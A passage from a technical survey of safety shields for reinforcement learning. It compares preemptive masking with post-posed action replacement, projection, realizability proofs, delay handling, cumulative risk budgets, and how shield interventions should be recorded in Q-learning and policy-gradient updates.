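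The highest-Q rule and masking differ when the agent explores. Suppose the robot picks one of its three actions at random, and the Q-table rates left above right. Under the highest-Q rule, the shield replaces forward with left, so the robot goes left two thirds of the time. A masked agent would choose left and right equally often. The rule turns some exploration back into exploitation, and if the Q-values rank the two actions wrongly, it favours the worse one. The rule also needs Q-values, and PPO usually learns only state values.

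### The agent's ranked list

Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the agent submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single one. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses a replacement itself only if every listed action is unsafe. At least one action is always safe in W, so the shield never has to choose a replacement itself if the agent ranks all its actions.

A DQN can produce the list by sorting its actions by Q-value, and a stochastic policy can do so by drawing actions one at a time without repeats. At the junction, the robot's first draw would be "forward" half the time, and the shield would reject it. The next draw would then be "left" with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and "right" with probability 0.6. Overall, the robot would go left with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 and right with probability 0.6, the same as under the mask. This holds for any policy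 with a complete list, because removing unsafe actions from the draw does not change the ratio between the probabilities of the safe ones. A post-posed shield can therefore produce the same behaviour as a preemptive one if the agent supplies enough alternatives.

Using a ranked list requires a change to the learner, since standard implementations return only one action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* notes that the designer also has to set the length of the list in advance. If the list is too short, the shield has to use its own rule in situations where most actions are unsafe. With continuous actions, no list can include every action, and the top entries may be nearly identical and all unsafe.

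### The nearest safe action

To find the safe action closest to the proposed one, a shield that uses projection solves an optimisation problem at each intervention:

```
minimise    dist(a, ã)
subject to  ã is in the permitted set
```

Here a is the proposed action, ã is the executed one, and dist is usually the straight-line distance. This works for continuous actions such as steering angles and motor thrusts, but rarely for discrete ones, because nothing determines whether left or right is closer to forward.

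The shield needs the permitted set in the form of constraints that an optimiser can handle. There are two common ways to write them:

- A *control barrier function* gives each state a number that falls to zero at the edge of the safe region, and the constraint limits how fast an action may lower it.
- *Model predictive control* looks several steps ahead and accepts an action only if later actions could keep the system within its limits and bring it to a region where a known controller can hold it.

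With a barrier function, the problem is often quick to solve if the action enters the system's equations linearly. Finding the function is hard, especially if obstacles move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a network to predict whether the system will stay safe over a fixed number of steps, instead of designing a barrier function by hand, so the projection is only as reliable as the network's predictions.

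Model predictive control is also harder to use when obstacles move, because the region where the system is safe at the end of the plan may change over time. If the optimiser finds no solution, the shield can follow the rest of the last plan that worked. Krasowski and colleagues needed a similar safeguard because small numerical errors sometimes made their projection problem unsolvable.

Projection makes the smallest change to each unsafe action, but it distorts exploration by concentrating actions at the limits of the safe range. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, values between −0.4 and 0.4 are safe, and an untrained policy proposes every value equally often. Projection turns 0.5, 0.7 and 1 into 0.4. The car steers at exactly 0.4 in 30% of steps and at exactly −0.4 in another 30%, and the other 40% are spread over the range between them. Random replacement would spread all steps evenly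 over the safe range. The concentration is greater at corners. If two motors each have a thrust limit of 0.4, projection maps every proposal that exceeds both limits to the single point (0.4, 0.4).

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. Because 0.5 and 1 lead to the same executed action, reward and next state, the agent cannot learn from the outcome that 0.5 was closer to being safe. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) adds that the learner may overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the shield has corrected, so its method trains the final policy to imitate the executed actions.

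Krasowski and colleagues observed that projecting an unsafe action to the edge of the permitted set often leaves the agent with few safe options afterwards, and that several unsafe proposals in a row can shrink the set to almost nothing. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the set.

Like the continuous masks, projection works best when the safe set is convex. Markgraf and colleagues assume convexity because it guarantees a unique nearest action. If a car can safely pass an obstacle on either side, the safe set is not convex, and a proposal to drive straight at the obstacle can be equally close to both safe ranges. A tiny change in the proposal then determines which side the car takes.

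### Making sure a safe replacement exists

All of these rules assume that at least one safe action exists. In a finite game, the winning region guarantees this. With continuous states and actions, an engineer may write safety rules that are individually reasonable but cannot all hold at once. For instance, if a robot that must stay a metre away from every wall is in a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the shield would detect the danger but have no safe action to execute.

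*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2024) presents a method for proving, before the agent runs, that a shield is realizable, meaning that it can produce a safe action in every situation that may arise. While the agent runs, the method uses a solver to find safe actions and an optimiser with a time limit to look for the one nearest to the agent's proposal. The proof guarantees that a safe action exists but does not limit how long it takes to compute, which matters for a robot that has to act many times a second.

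The proof is not possible for every specification, because no algorithm can settle the question in all cases for rules that compare values from different time steps, such as "y must always be greater than the previous value of x". Kim and colleagues therefore restrict their specifications to a simpler class for which an algorithm always gives an answer. Engineers can still include some of the system's dynamics by writing them into the individual conditions.

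*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses specifications that fail the realizability check, where the engineer needs to know which requirements conflict. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every non-blocking shield is realizable. A shield is non-blocking if it permits at least one action at the start and every permitted action leads only to situations where it again permits at least one. An agent that has obeyed such a shield so far can always continue to do so, whatever the environment does. Realizability can therefore be proved by checking single steps instead of endless runs.

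### Computing cost

According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to mask discrete actions grows in proportion to the number of actions, while the computation for a ready fallback stays constant. The hypersonic vehicle has 20 actions, so computing a mask during flight would take 20 checks per step, compared with one check for a post-posed shield, plus the fallback when necessary.

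The gap grows when an action has several parts, as in µRTS. A post-posed shield can check the one complete combination the agent proposed instead of masking each part separately.

How much of this advantage remains depends on the replacement rule:

| Rule | Work after an unsafe proposal |
|---|---|
| fixed fallback | run one prepared controller |
| random action | check draws until one is safe, or compute the permitted set |
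| lowest risk or highest Q-value | usually compare all permitted actions |
| ranked list | check down the list until an action is safe |
| projection | solve an optimisation problem |

A shield that has to compute the whole permitted set to find a replacement loses the advantage in the steps where it intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues see a fallback controller as the only feasible choice in time-critical tasks where computing the set takes too long. Projection can sometimes skip its computationally demanding optimisation step. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Cheng and colleagues in which a neural network first estimates the correction, and the optimiser runs only if the adjusted action is still unsafe.

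These savings matter little if the shield has computed everything in advance. In TempestPy, for example, both wrappers read from the same stored table of risks. The savings apply mainly to continuous or very large systems, where the shield has to check actions while the agent runs.

### Replacing an action early

A shield that intervenes only at the last safe moment may have to do so abruptly. For a robot arm working next to a person, the fallback is typically an emergency stop, which strains the hardware and takes time to recover from. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid these stops by replacing risky actions earlier.

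Each action in this system lasts several short time steps. At every step, the shield checks whether the arm could carry out one more step of the movement and then brake without hitting anything. If it could not, the arm follows the last braking movement that passed the check. This keeps the arm safe, but it often stops halfway through a movement.

Thumm and colleagues add a second check before the movement begins. It covers the whole action followed by braking, and takes into account everywhere that a person or obstacle could move in the meantime. If a collision is possible, the program replaces the action in one of two ways:

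- *Proactive replacement* draws random actions until one passes the check. If none passes within a set number of draws, the robot executes a neutral action, such as not moving.
- *Proactive projection* keeps the direction of the planned movement but shortens it to the longest stretch that is free of obstacles. If the robot is already too close to an obstacle, it moves to the nearest point outside the danger zone.

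The original shield continues to run underneath, so a poor early replacement can cause an emergency stop but not a collision.

In a simulated task where an arm with six joints reaches for a target near a person, the original shield intervened in 2.5% of the agent's steps. Random replacement and projection each reduced this to around 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a small robot drives around obstacles, random replacement often failed to find an action that passed the check, so it prevented fewer interventions. Projection still prevented most of them but slightly reduced the reward.

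Early replacement departs from the principle that a shield should change an action only when it must, because the person may move away before the arm arrives, in which case the planned action would have been fine. But the arm moves more smoothly, and the agent gets an alternative action instead of an emergency stop. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea from one action to several and uses simulated experience to choose a replacement that also makes progress on the task.

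## Whether the two placements give the same safety guarantee

For shields designed for the worst case, the two placements provably give the same guarantee if the agent chooses only from the preemptive shield's list of safe actions, a safe action always exists, and nothing changes while the agent is choosing. Real systems can break each of these assumptions, and the placements then differ. Probabilistic shields have a further weakness in either placement.

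### The guarantee and its proof

The guarantee applies to traces, which are the sequences of observations and executed actions in a run, such as "93 litres, open; 95 litres, open; 97 litres, open". Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield correct if every trace that the environment, the shield and the learner can produce together satisfies the specification, and the shield leaves at least one action available at every step. The guarantee holds as long as the environment does only what the model allows. It doesn't depend on the learner's skill, so it covers an untrained agent that chooses at random.

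The proof follows the run step by step:

1. The run starts in the winning region W. If it does not, no shield exists for this specification, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirements where possible.
2. Suppose the run is in W at some step. By the definition of W, the agent can stay safe from there whatever the environment does. So for every observation the model allows, at least one action leads to another state in W. The permitted set is not empty, and the shield cannot get stuck.
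3. The executed action belongs to the permitted set, so the next state is also in W, and the argument starts again from step 2.

A run that stays in W can reach the specification's error state only after the environment has deviated from the model. If the environment conforms to the model, the run never violates the specification.

The shield's placement matters only in step 3. With a preemptive shield, the agent picks the action from the permitted set, while with a post-posed shield, the executed action is either a proposal that leads into W or a replacement that does. Alshiekh and colleagues write out the proof only for the preemptive shield and remark that the post-posed case is similar.

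### Why neither shield can forbid less

A shield that allowed only one action in each state could give the same guarantee and leave the agent nothing to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove a second property, minimal interference, which means that the shield forbids an action only if it could not safely allow that action.

The proof builds a new environment from the abstract model by giving every move the model allows the same probability. This environment fits everything observed so far, because those observations were all possible under the model. Any action the shield forbids leads out of W, and from there the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. Violating a safety specification takes only finitely many steps, each of which has a positive probability in the new environment, so no learner could then reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

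A valve that closes when the tank holds 3 litres must stay closed for three seconds. If the level is equally likely to hold steady or drop by a litre each second, the tank has a 1/8 probability of running dry in that time.

The safety argument depends only on where an action leads, so it applies to both placements. A post-posed shield replaces a proposed action exactly when a preemptive shield would leave that action off its list.

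### Why the possible behaviours are the same

The two shields also allow the same set of behaviours. This takes two steps to prove, one for each direction.

Under a preemptive shield, an agent's masked policy gives every forbidden action a probability of zero. If an engineer puts a post-posed shield behind this agent, the shield has nothing to replace, and the agent behaves as before. Any behavior that is possible under a preemptive shield is therefore also possible under a post-posed one.

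For the other direction, take any policy π and any replacement rule. If ρ(a|b) is the probability that the rule replaces an unsafe proposal b with a, the earlier formula for the executed actions becomes:

```
π̂(a) = π(a) + Σ π(b) · ρ(a|b)     if a is permitted (the sum runs over unsafe b)
π̂(a) = 0                           otherwise
```

The probabilities in π̂ add up to 1 because the rule moves the whole probability of each unsafe proposal to permitted actions. So π̂ is a policy that chooses only permitted actions, and an agent under a preemptive shield could follow it directly. For example, a masked robot at the junction could go left 20% of the time and right 80%, as the unmasked robot does when its shield always substitutes "right".

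Since this works in every situation, the two placements allow the same traces and the same best possible return. But a particular network with fixed scores may behave differently under the two shields, as the junction robot does. The result also does not determine which policy a learner will find.

In the second step, the policy π̂ may depend on the shield state even if π does not. For example, if an agent sees only the water level and always proposes "open" at 95 litres, whether it opens the valve still depends on the valve's history. A masked agent's actions can also depend on that history, because its list of allowed actions changes with it.

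With continuous actions, the learner may also be unable to represent π̂. In the steering example, projection made the car steer at exactly 0.4 in 30% of steps. A bell curve cut off at the edges of the safe range cannot put 30% of its probability on a single value. This limits which behaviours a masked learner can copy, but it does not affect safety.

### Converting one shield into the other

Researchers have used this equivalence to build one kind of shield from the other. Cano and colleagues use their winning strategy as the preemptive list. The post-posed shield keeps the agent's proposed action if it is on the list and otherwise offers the listed actions as replacements.

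In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build shields without a ready-made model. Their program infers a finite-state model from the agent's experience during training and regularly rebuilds the shield from it. The shield is preemptive, but an appendix shows how to make it post-posed by having it choose one action from its list of safe actions, preferably the agent's own proposal if that is safe. This requires no information beyond what the preemptive shield already has.

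Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give formulas for both directions. Their shields work on the agent's whole probability distribution d over actions instead of a single drawn action, and they may use the history h of the run:

```
pre(h)     = { d : post(h, d) = d }
post(h, d) = d                                   if d ∈ pre(h)
post(h, d) = d restricted to the safest actions  otherwise
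```

The first formula collects the choices that the post-posed shield leaves unchanged. It does not include the replacement rule, so the conversion loses that rule. For example, two shields that differ only in whether they replace a rejected choice with a move left or a move right have the same preemptive counterpart. Converting back gives both shields the rule in the last line, which keeps only the safest actions and rescales their probabilities.

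In a worst-case shield, that rule gives the same result as the masked softmax, so a post-posed shield can reproduce the mask exactly if it receives the agent's probabilities before the agent draws an action.

### A list needs something to enforce it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions and relies on it to choose from that list. Cano and colleagues define a controller by the set of actions it would take, and a preemptive shield leaves it only the actions that are in both that set and the list. If the controller's set contains only forbidden actions, nothing is left, whereas a post-posed shield would still supply an alternative. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) accordingly pairs a preemptive shield with a "pre-shield-ready agent", which takes the list as an additional input.

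An agent may receive the list and still ignore it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, train language models to choose chess moves from a list in the prompt. They use the list for exploration, not safety. If the model has not yet found the best move, they remove the moves it has tried and ask again. A program checks each answer, and a move outside the list brings a fixed penalty and ends the attempt.

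The method deliberately does not change the model's output probabilities, so the model can still pick a move that is not on the list. Zhang and colleagues call this a soft constraint, which becomes a hard one only as the penalty grows without limit. Even rare lapses matter over a long run, because an agent with a 0.1% chance of picking a forbidden action at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand steps.

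A finite penalty can even make a forbidden action attractive. If every further step earns a negative reward, the agent may lose less reward by taking the penalty and ending the run. This does not happen when the model picks a single chess move, because every move on the list earns between 0 and 1 and every other answer earns less than 0.

In training, a forbidden chess move does no harm, because the program ends the attempt before anyone plays the move. A robot would need a similar check between the agent and the motors, which would act as a post-posed shield. Zhang and colleagues use such a check when their models play full games. If an answer is illegal or unreadable, the program prompts the model again, and after three failed attempts it counts the game as lost.

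A programming error can have the same effect as an agent that ignores the shield. For example, a DQN might apply the mask when it acts greedily but not when it explores at random. Its random actions could then be unsafe, even if the shield computed every list of safe actions correctly. The same error would do no harm with a post-posed shield, because the shield checks every action the agent selects.

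Engineers can guard against this by using both placements. The agent chooses from the list of allowed actions, and a second check blocks any action that is not on it. By the first step of the equivalence proof, this check never changes the behaviour of an agent that always chooses from the list, so if it intervenes, the learner has a fault. For a shield with a stored table, the check adds one lookup per step.

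### When no action is safe

A worst-case shield always has a safe action available inside the winning region, but a run can leave that region if the model is wrong. Under a probabilistic shield, a run can reach a state where every action exceeds the risk threshold, even if the model is right.

The game used by Alshiekh and colleagues counts as won once the environment behaves in a way the model rules out, so their shield permits every action from then on. Suppose the tank's level rises by 3 litres in one second, although the model allows at most 2. Both shields are in effect off from that moment, because the preemptive shield lists both "open" and "close" at every step and the post-posed shield passes on every proposal, even "open" at 99 litres.

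This makes sense for the proof, which only has to cover environments that fit the model, but an engineer who wants protection after that point has to add it separately. Some model errors never show up as a contradiction. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the model treats a harmful state as harmless, neither placement will keep the agent out of it.

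Waga and colleagues build shields from experience, and the incomplete model weakens the safety guarantee. Their shield has to permit actions it has no information about yet, since the agent could not explore otherwise. In a car-racing task, it reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77% compared with training without a shield. In a small grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the reduction was only about 20%. A post-posed version would use the same model and have the same gaps.

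Empty lists also occur in practice. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) tested shields in a driving simulator, where a car had to slow down for pedestrians near a crosswalk. Because the model rounds positions and speeds, the car occasionally reached a state with no permitted action. The car never violated the specification in these tests, but the shield could not guarantee that it wouldn't.

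For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, which can be a fixed action such as braking or landing, or whichever action is safest. Here the two placements can come apart. Suppose a car is on an icy road, the risk threshold is 0.05, and the shield has calculated these risks:

| Action | Risk |
|---|---|
| steer around the obstacle | 0.08 |
| brake | 0.30 |
| continue | 0.60 |

In Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy, the two shields can choose different actions when no action is safe. The preemptive shield's lowest-risk rule makes the car steer around the obstacle. The post-posed shield uses the user's replacement function, which is supposed to return a safe action. If that function always returns "brake", the car brakes at a risk of 0.30, even if the agent proposed steering.

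If the user's function returns the action with the lowest risk instead, both shields do the same thing, so the difference comes from the software's settings and not from the placement. Safe padding, an earlier method that Waga and colleagues compared with their shield, worked differently. It often found no safe action, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield.

A post-posed shield needs a rule for replacing unsafe actions, so its designer has to think about what happens when the agent proposes one. The designer of a preemptive shield can more easily forget that the list of safe actions might be empty.

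### When the situation changes before the agent acts

The safety proofs assume a game in which the environment waits while the agent chooses. A real environment keeps changing during that time, so the two placements face different delays. A preemptive shield computes its list of allowed actions before the agent chooses, so a slow agent acts on an outdated list, while a post-posed shield checks the action after the agent has chosen it.

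The following comparison is reasoned from this order of events, not from an experiment. In the crosswalk model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a pedestrian can move 1 metre every half second. If the agent takes a second to choose, the pedestrian may be 2 metres closer by the time the car acts, and an action on the preemptive shield's list may no longer be safe. A post-posed shield can avoid most of this delay by taking a new sensor reading just before its check, but it has no advantage if it uses the same reading as the agent. Any delay between the check and the motors affects both placements.

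Cano Córdoba and colleagues include delay in the game, so their post-posed shield accounts for the fact that its latest information may be several steps old. The shield computes every state the system could have reached since then, given the actions already under way, and allows a new action only if it is safe in all of them. In one driving scenario, the shield made the car brake earlier as the assumed delay grew. In another, with a second car at an uncontrolled intersection, the shielded car avoided a collision in every test.

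A shield that accounts for delay takes longer to compute. The pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps, or 1.5 seconds. Such a shield is also more cautious, because it prepares for the worst thing the other car or the pedestrian could have done during the delay, which often does not happen.

The same method would work for a preemptive shield if the assumed delay included the time the agent takes to choose. Its guarantee would then hold again, but it would offer fewer actions than a post-posed shield could allow with a newer reading. The difference would hardly matter for an agent that chooses in a few milliseconds.

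### Risk that adds up

A probabilistic shield checks each action against a risk threshold, but this threshold does not limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a small example. An agent passes through four states in a row. In each state, action A is harmless, and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of at most 0.1 over the four steps.

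In the first state, the shield can allow B, because the agent could choose A from then on and stay within the limit. If the agent survives, the shield applies the same reasoning in the second state, and again in the third and fourth. An agent that takes B every time runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, more than three times the limit:

| Number of times the agent takes B | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 |
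| 2 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.344 |

The placement makes no difference. A preemptive shield lists action B as safe in all four states, and a post-posed shield allows it all four times.

Könighofer and colleagues consider two alternatives. The shield could forbid B altogether, which works here but in other systems often leaves no permitted actions, even though safe policies exist. Or it could record that the agent has taken B and forbid it from then on. They object that this tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and that it restricts the agent because of a risk that did not materialise, so they prefer to let the shield allow B each time. That is reasonable if the threshold is meant to limit the risk from the current step onward, but it fails if the threshold is meant to limit the risk of a whole mission.

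Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can solve this problem completely. In their example, the agent enters one of two states with equal probability. In each state, it can take a harmless action or an unsafe one that certainly leads to a bad state, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one of the two states meets this limit, whichever state that is.

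An ideal shield would not change either of these policies. But it observes only one of the two states in any run, and it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If it allows the fatal action in both states, it also allows a policy that always takes that action, which has a total risk of 1. A shield that keeps the total risk within the limit must therefore block at least one safe policy. This is true whether the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions or corrects the action the agent chooses.

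Designers have to choose which safe policies to give up. Heck and colleagues build a pessimistic shield by assuming that the agent behaves as badly as possible in every situation the shield does not see. This shield keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only the same actions as a worst-case shield. They build an optimistic shield on the opposite assumption. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. They also build shields that start out strict and permit more actions as they process more recorded histories. These shields always keep to the limit, but they may need very many histories before they become permissive.

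Another approach, used in *RECREG*, assigns a risk budget to each step. The agent may take an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy stays within that step's budget. If the budgets add up to at most 0.1, the total risk is also at most 0.1, provided the backup policy is safe enough from the start. In the four-state example, an equal split gives each step 0.025, and the shield never permits B. If the first step gets the entire budget, the shield permits B only at that step.

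*ProSh* (2025) attaches the budget to the agent's state instead, so the agent can choose when to use it. In this example, an agent that starts with a budget of 0.1 could save it by choosing A and take B once, in any state. If it survived, it would have no budget left and would have to choose A from then on.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a safety level to the state and restricts the probabilities the agent may assign to its actions. Any policy that depends only on the current state and safety level is then safe. This allows more than a yes/no mask can express. For example, an agent that takes B with probability 0.25 in each of the four states has a total risk of only 0.096.

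A post-posed shield that receives only the drawn action cannot distinguish this agent from one that always takes B. In some runs, the cautious agent draws B twice by chance. If the shield allowed the first B, it has to block the second, because an agent that always takes B has a risk of 0.19. To avoid blocking the cautious agent, the shield would have to receive the agent's action probabilities, as the shields of Heck and colleagues do.

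## What the agent is told when the shield intervenes

Under a preemptive shield, the robot at the junction never proposes forward, so it learns nothing about that action. Under a post-posed shield, the robot can propose forward, but the shield makes it go left or right instead, and the reward it receives comes from that move. The programmer has to decide which action the learner should credit with the reward.

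With a mask over discrete actions, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so there is no choice about which to record. With a continuous mask they can differ, and the record has to contain the agent's own output. The steering mask from the earlier example turns an output of 0.5 into 0.2. If the learner records that 0.2 earned a high reward, it will output 0.2 next time, and the mask will turn that into 0.08. Krasowski and colleagues warn of this inconsistency.

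A designer can still give a masked agent some information through the reward, for instance with a penalty that depends on how much the mask has reduced the agent's choice of actions. Krasowski and colleagues consider it an open question whether agents learn better with information about the mask.

### Four ways to record an intervention

In the post-posed design of Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner always updates the executed action with the reward that followed. They give two options for the proposed action:

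- *Punish it.* The learner assigns the proposed action a fixed negative reward. The agent can then learn that the action is a bad choice without ever causing a violation.
- *Credit it with the reward received.* The agent then has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, and its final policy may well contain some.

The shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because punishment discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the agent stops making them. If the agent submits a ranked list, the learner can make several updates in one step. For example, if all three listed actions are unsafe and the shield executes a fourth, the learner can update all four.

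Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of learning tuple, the record the agent learns from. In all four, the next state is the one that actually followed.

| Learning tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| naive | proposed | reward received |
| adaption penalty | proposed | reward received, minus a penalty |
| safe action | executed | reward received |
| both | one record for each action | as in "adaption penalty" and "safe action" |

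Suppose the robot proposes forward, the shield executes right, the reward is 1 and the run ends. All Q-values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the penalty lowers the reward by 2. Each update then moves a value halfway from 0 to the recorded reward:

| Learning tuple | Calculation | Forward | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive | forward: 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| adaption penalty | forward: 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 − 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
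| safe action | right: 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | the two calculations above | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither option from Alshiekh and colleagues quite matches any of these rows. Their punishment replaces the reward instead of adding to it, so a punishment of −2 would leave forward at −1 and right at 0.5. Crediting the proposed action would leave both at 0.5, which none of the four tuples does.

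Krasowski and colleagues list 17 general methods that replace or project actions. Six train with the adaption penalty, five with the naive tuple and two with the safe-action tuple. The other four use a special learning algorithm, add the shield only after training, or have no tuple listed.

With the naive tuple, the value of forward eventually reaches 1, the same as the value of right. This is the correct value for issuing the command "forward" with this shield in place. If the shield picked its replacement at random, the value would settle around 2.5, the average of 4 for left and 1 for right. If it always substituted left, forward would look as good as left, and the robot could keep proposing it indefinitely unless a penalty broke the tie.

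### When the blocked action keeps its starting value

With the safe-action tuple, the value of forward never changes. This does no harm in the example above, since left soon rises above 0 and the robot prefers it. But now subtract 5 from every reward, so that left earns −1 and right earns −4. Left is still better than right by 3. After long training, with right as the fixed replacement, the Q-table looks like this:

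| Learning tuple | Left | Right | Forward | Greedy proposal | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive | −1 | −4 | −4 | left | left |
| adaption penalty | −1 | −4 | −6 | left | left |
| safe action | −1 | −4 | 0 | forward | right |
| both | −1 | −4 | −6 | left | left |

In the safe-action row, the robot proposes forward because its value, 0, is the highest in the table. The shield sends the robot right instead, and the learner records the −4 under "right". Forward still has a value of 0, so on the next visit the robot proposes it again and is sent right again, although left is better. Exploration doesn't help, because even if the robot occasionally tries left and learns that it earns −1, nothing lowers the value of forward.

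The unmasked maximum in Q-learning caused the same kind of error, and the remedy is the same. The agent should compare only permitted actions, both when it chooses and when it computes the update target. Otherwise the inflated 0 also spreads to the states that lead to the junction. *RECREG* builds action replacement into the update target for this purpose. A ranked list would also solve the problem at the junction itself, because the robot would list forward, left and right in that order, and the shield would execute left.

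A fixed punishment can fail in a similar way if it replaces the reward. Subtracting 10 instead of 5 from the original rewards gives left −6 and right −9. Replacing forward's reward with a punishment of −2 then makes forward the highest entry in the table. The adaption penalty avoids this because it is added to the reward received, which puts forward at −11.

### Why policy gradient methods need the proposed action

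The choice matters more for on-policy algorithms such as PPO. With the robot's original rewards and policy (probability 0.2 for left, 0.3 for right and 0.5 for forward), a shield that always replaces forward with right gives an average reward of 1.6.

Consider what happens if the learner raises the logit for "right". The extra probability comes partly from forward, which makes no difference, because a forward proposal ends in a right turn anyway. The rest comes from left, which costs the robot 3 each time. The true gradient for right is therefore negative. The two tuples give these average gradients:

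| | Left | Right | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive tuple (equal to the true gradient) | 0.48 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Safe-action tuple | 0.48 | 0.32 | −0.80 |

The entries for right come from weighting each recorded action's gradient by its frequency and reward:

```
naive:        0.2 · 4 · (−0.3) + 0.3 · 1 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 1 · (−0.3) = −0.18
safe action:  0.2 · 4 · (−0.3) + 0.8 · 1 · 0.7                    =  0.32
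```

The safe-action tuple moves the probability of the action "right" in the wrong direction. It records "right" in 80% of visits, and the learner treats each one as the policy's own choice, although the policy proposes "right" only 30% of the time.

Subtracting the average reward of 1.6, as most implementations do in some form, leaves the average naive gradient unchanged. The safe-action gradient becomes 0.48, −0.48 and 0. The gradient for "right" now has the correct sign but is too large in magnitude, and the gradient for "forward" is zero even though proposing it earns less than the average.

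The naive tuple is unbiased because the shield counts as part of the environment. The policy gradient theorem uses the probability of the action the policy drew and the reward that followed. It still holds when a shield changes what that action does, just as it would if a motor or the wind did. Despite its similar name, the naive masking that Huang and Ontañón warned against is closer to the safe-action tuple, since in both cases actions are drawn from one distribution and the gradient is computed from another.

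A policy gradient method can learn from executed actions if it uses their true probabilities. The robot executes right with probability 0.8, and the gradient of the log of this probability with respect to right's logit is 0.075. Using 0.075 in place of 0.7 in the second calculation gives −0.18 again. The programmer has to know the replacement rule and differentiate through it. If the shield uses projection, there is generally no formula for the executed action's probability, because every unsafe proposal is moved to the edge of the safe set.

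Markgraf and colleagues describe a way around this. The learner combines the reward from the executed action with the log-probability of the proposed action, and the gradient is still unbiased, as Gros and colleagues proved for projection. Markgraf and colleagues also show that, with this method, it often makes no difference whether the programmer treats the shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Both views produce identical updates at every step if the critic (the network that estimates values) estimates only state values. Their proof covers basic policy gradient methods such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), but they leave out PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) because those algorithms add further modifications.

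### Conflicting advice

Published recommendations disagree about which action to credit. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a post-posed shield can disrupt the link between an action and its reward, and recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose. Ghoshana Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this a general rule, the executed-action principle, under which the learning target must correspond to the action that affected the system. Otherwise, Bista argues, the value function assigns outcomes to actions that never took place.

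Krasowski and colleagues recommend the adaption penalty where possible and the safe-action tuple only for off-policy learners. In their experiments, agents with action replacement performed worse when they used the safe-action tuple, most visibly with PPO. They suspect this is because replacement often executes an action that the policy was unlikely to choose.

For PPO, the calculation above supports Krasowski and colleagues, because an update that simply replaces the proposed action with the executed one is biased. Bista's argument applies to critics that take an action as input, as in SAC. PPO's critic estimates the value of a state, so it has no action label to correct. Bista's sample code stores both the proposed and the executed action, which would let a programmer train an action-value critic on the executed action and compute the policy's log-probability from the proposed one.

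Q-learning can work with either label. The agent learns the value of proposing an action from the naive tuple, and the value of executing one from the safe-action tuple. It can reliably choose actions using the second kind of value only if it ignores the values of forbidden actions, as the example with negative rewards showed.

The safe-action tuple also makes better use of data. In some states, the hypersonic vehicle has only one permitted action out of 20, and a post-posed shield would replace any of the other 19 with it. With the naive tuple, a table-based learner would have to learn the same value separately for all 20 actions, whereas with the safe-action tuple it would collect all the evidence in one entry.

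This tuple requires extra computation with off-policy actor-critic methods such as SAC. The update target uses the value of the action the policy would take in the next state. That action may be unsafe, and a critic trained only on executed actions has no training data for it. Markgraf and colleagues therefore project the next action too, which means running the shield again for the records in every training batch. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, a single projection for a team of 20 robots takes 16.9 milliseconds, so a batch of 256 such records would take more than four seconds if the shield handled them one at a time.

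### Many proposals with one effect

Action aliasing, where several proposed actions lead to the same executed action, is mostly a minor problem with three discrete actions, but with continuous actions and projection it can prevent the agent from learning at all.

In the steering example, where values between −0.4 and 0.4 are safe, suppose the best value is 0.2 but the policy proposes 0.7, so the shield executes 0.4. Some algorithms use a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action instead of a distribution, and improve it by following the critic's slope toward higher-valued actions. Under the naive tuple, every proposal from 0.4 to 1 has the same outcome, so a perfect critic is flat over this range. Its slope at 0.7 is zero, so the policy keeps proposing 0.7 and the car keeps steering at 0.4.

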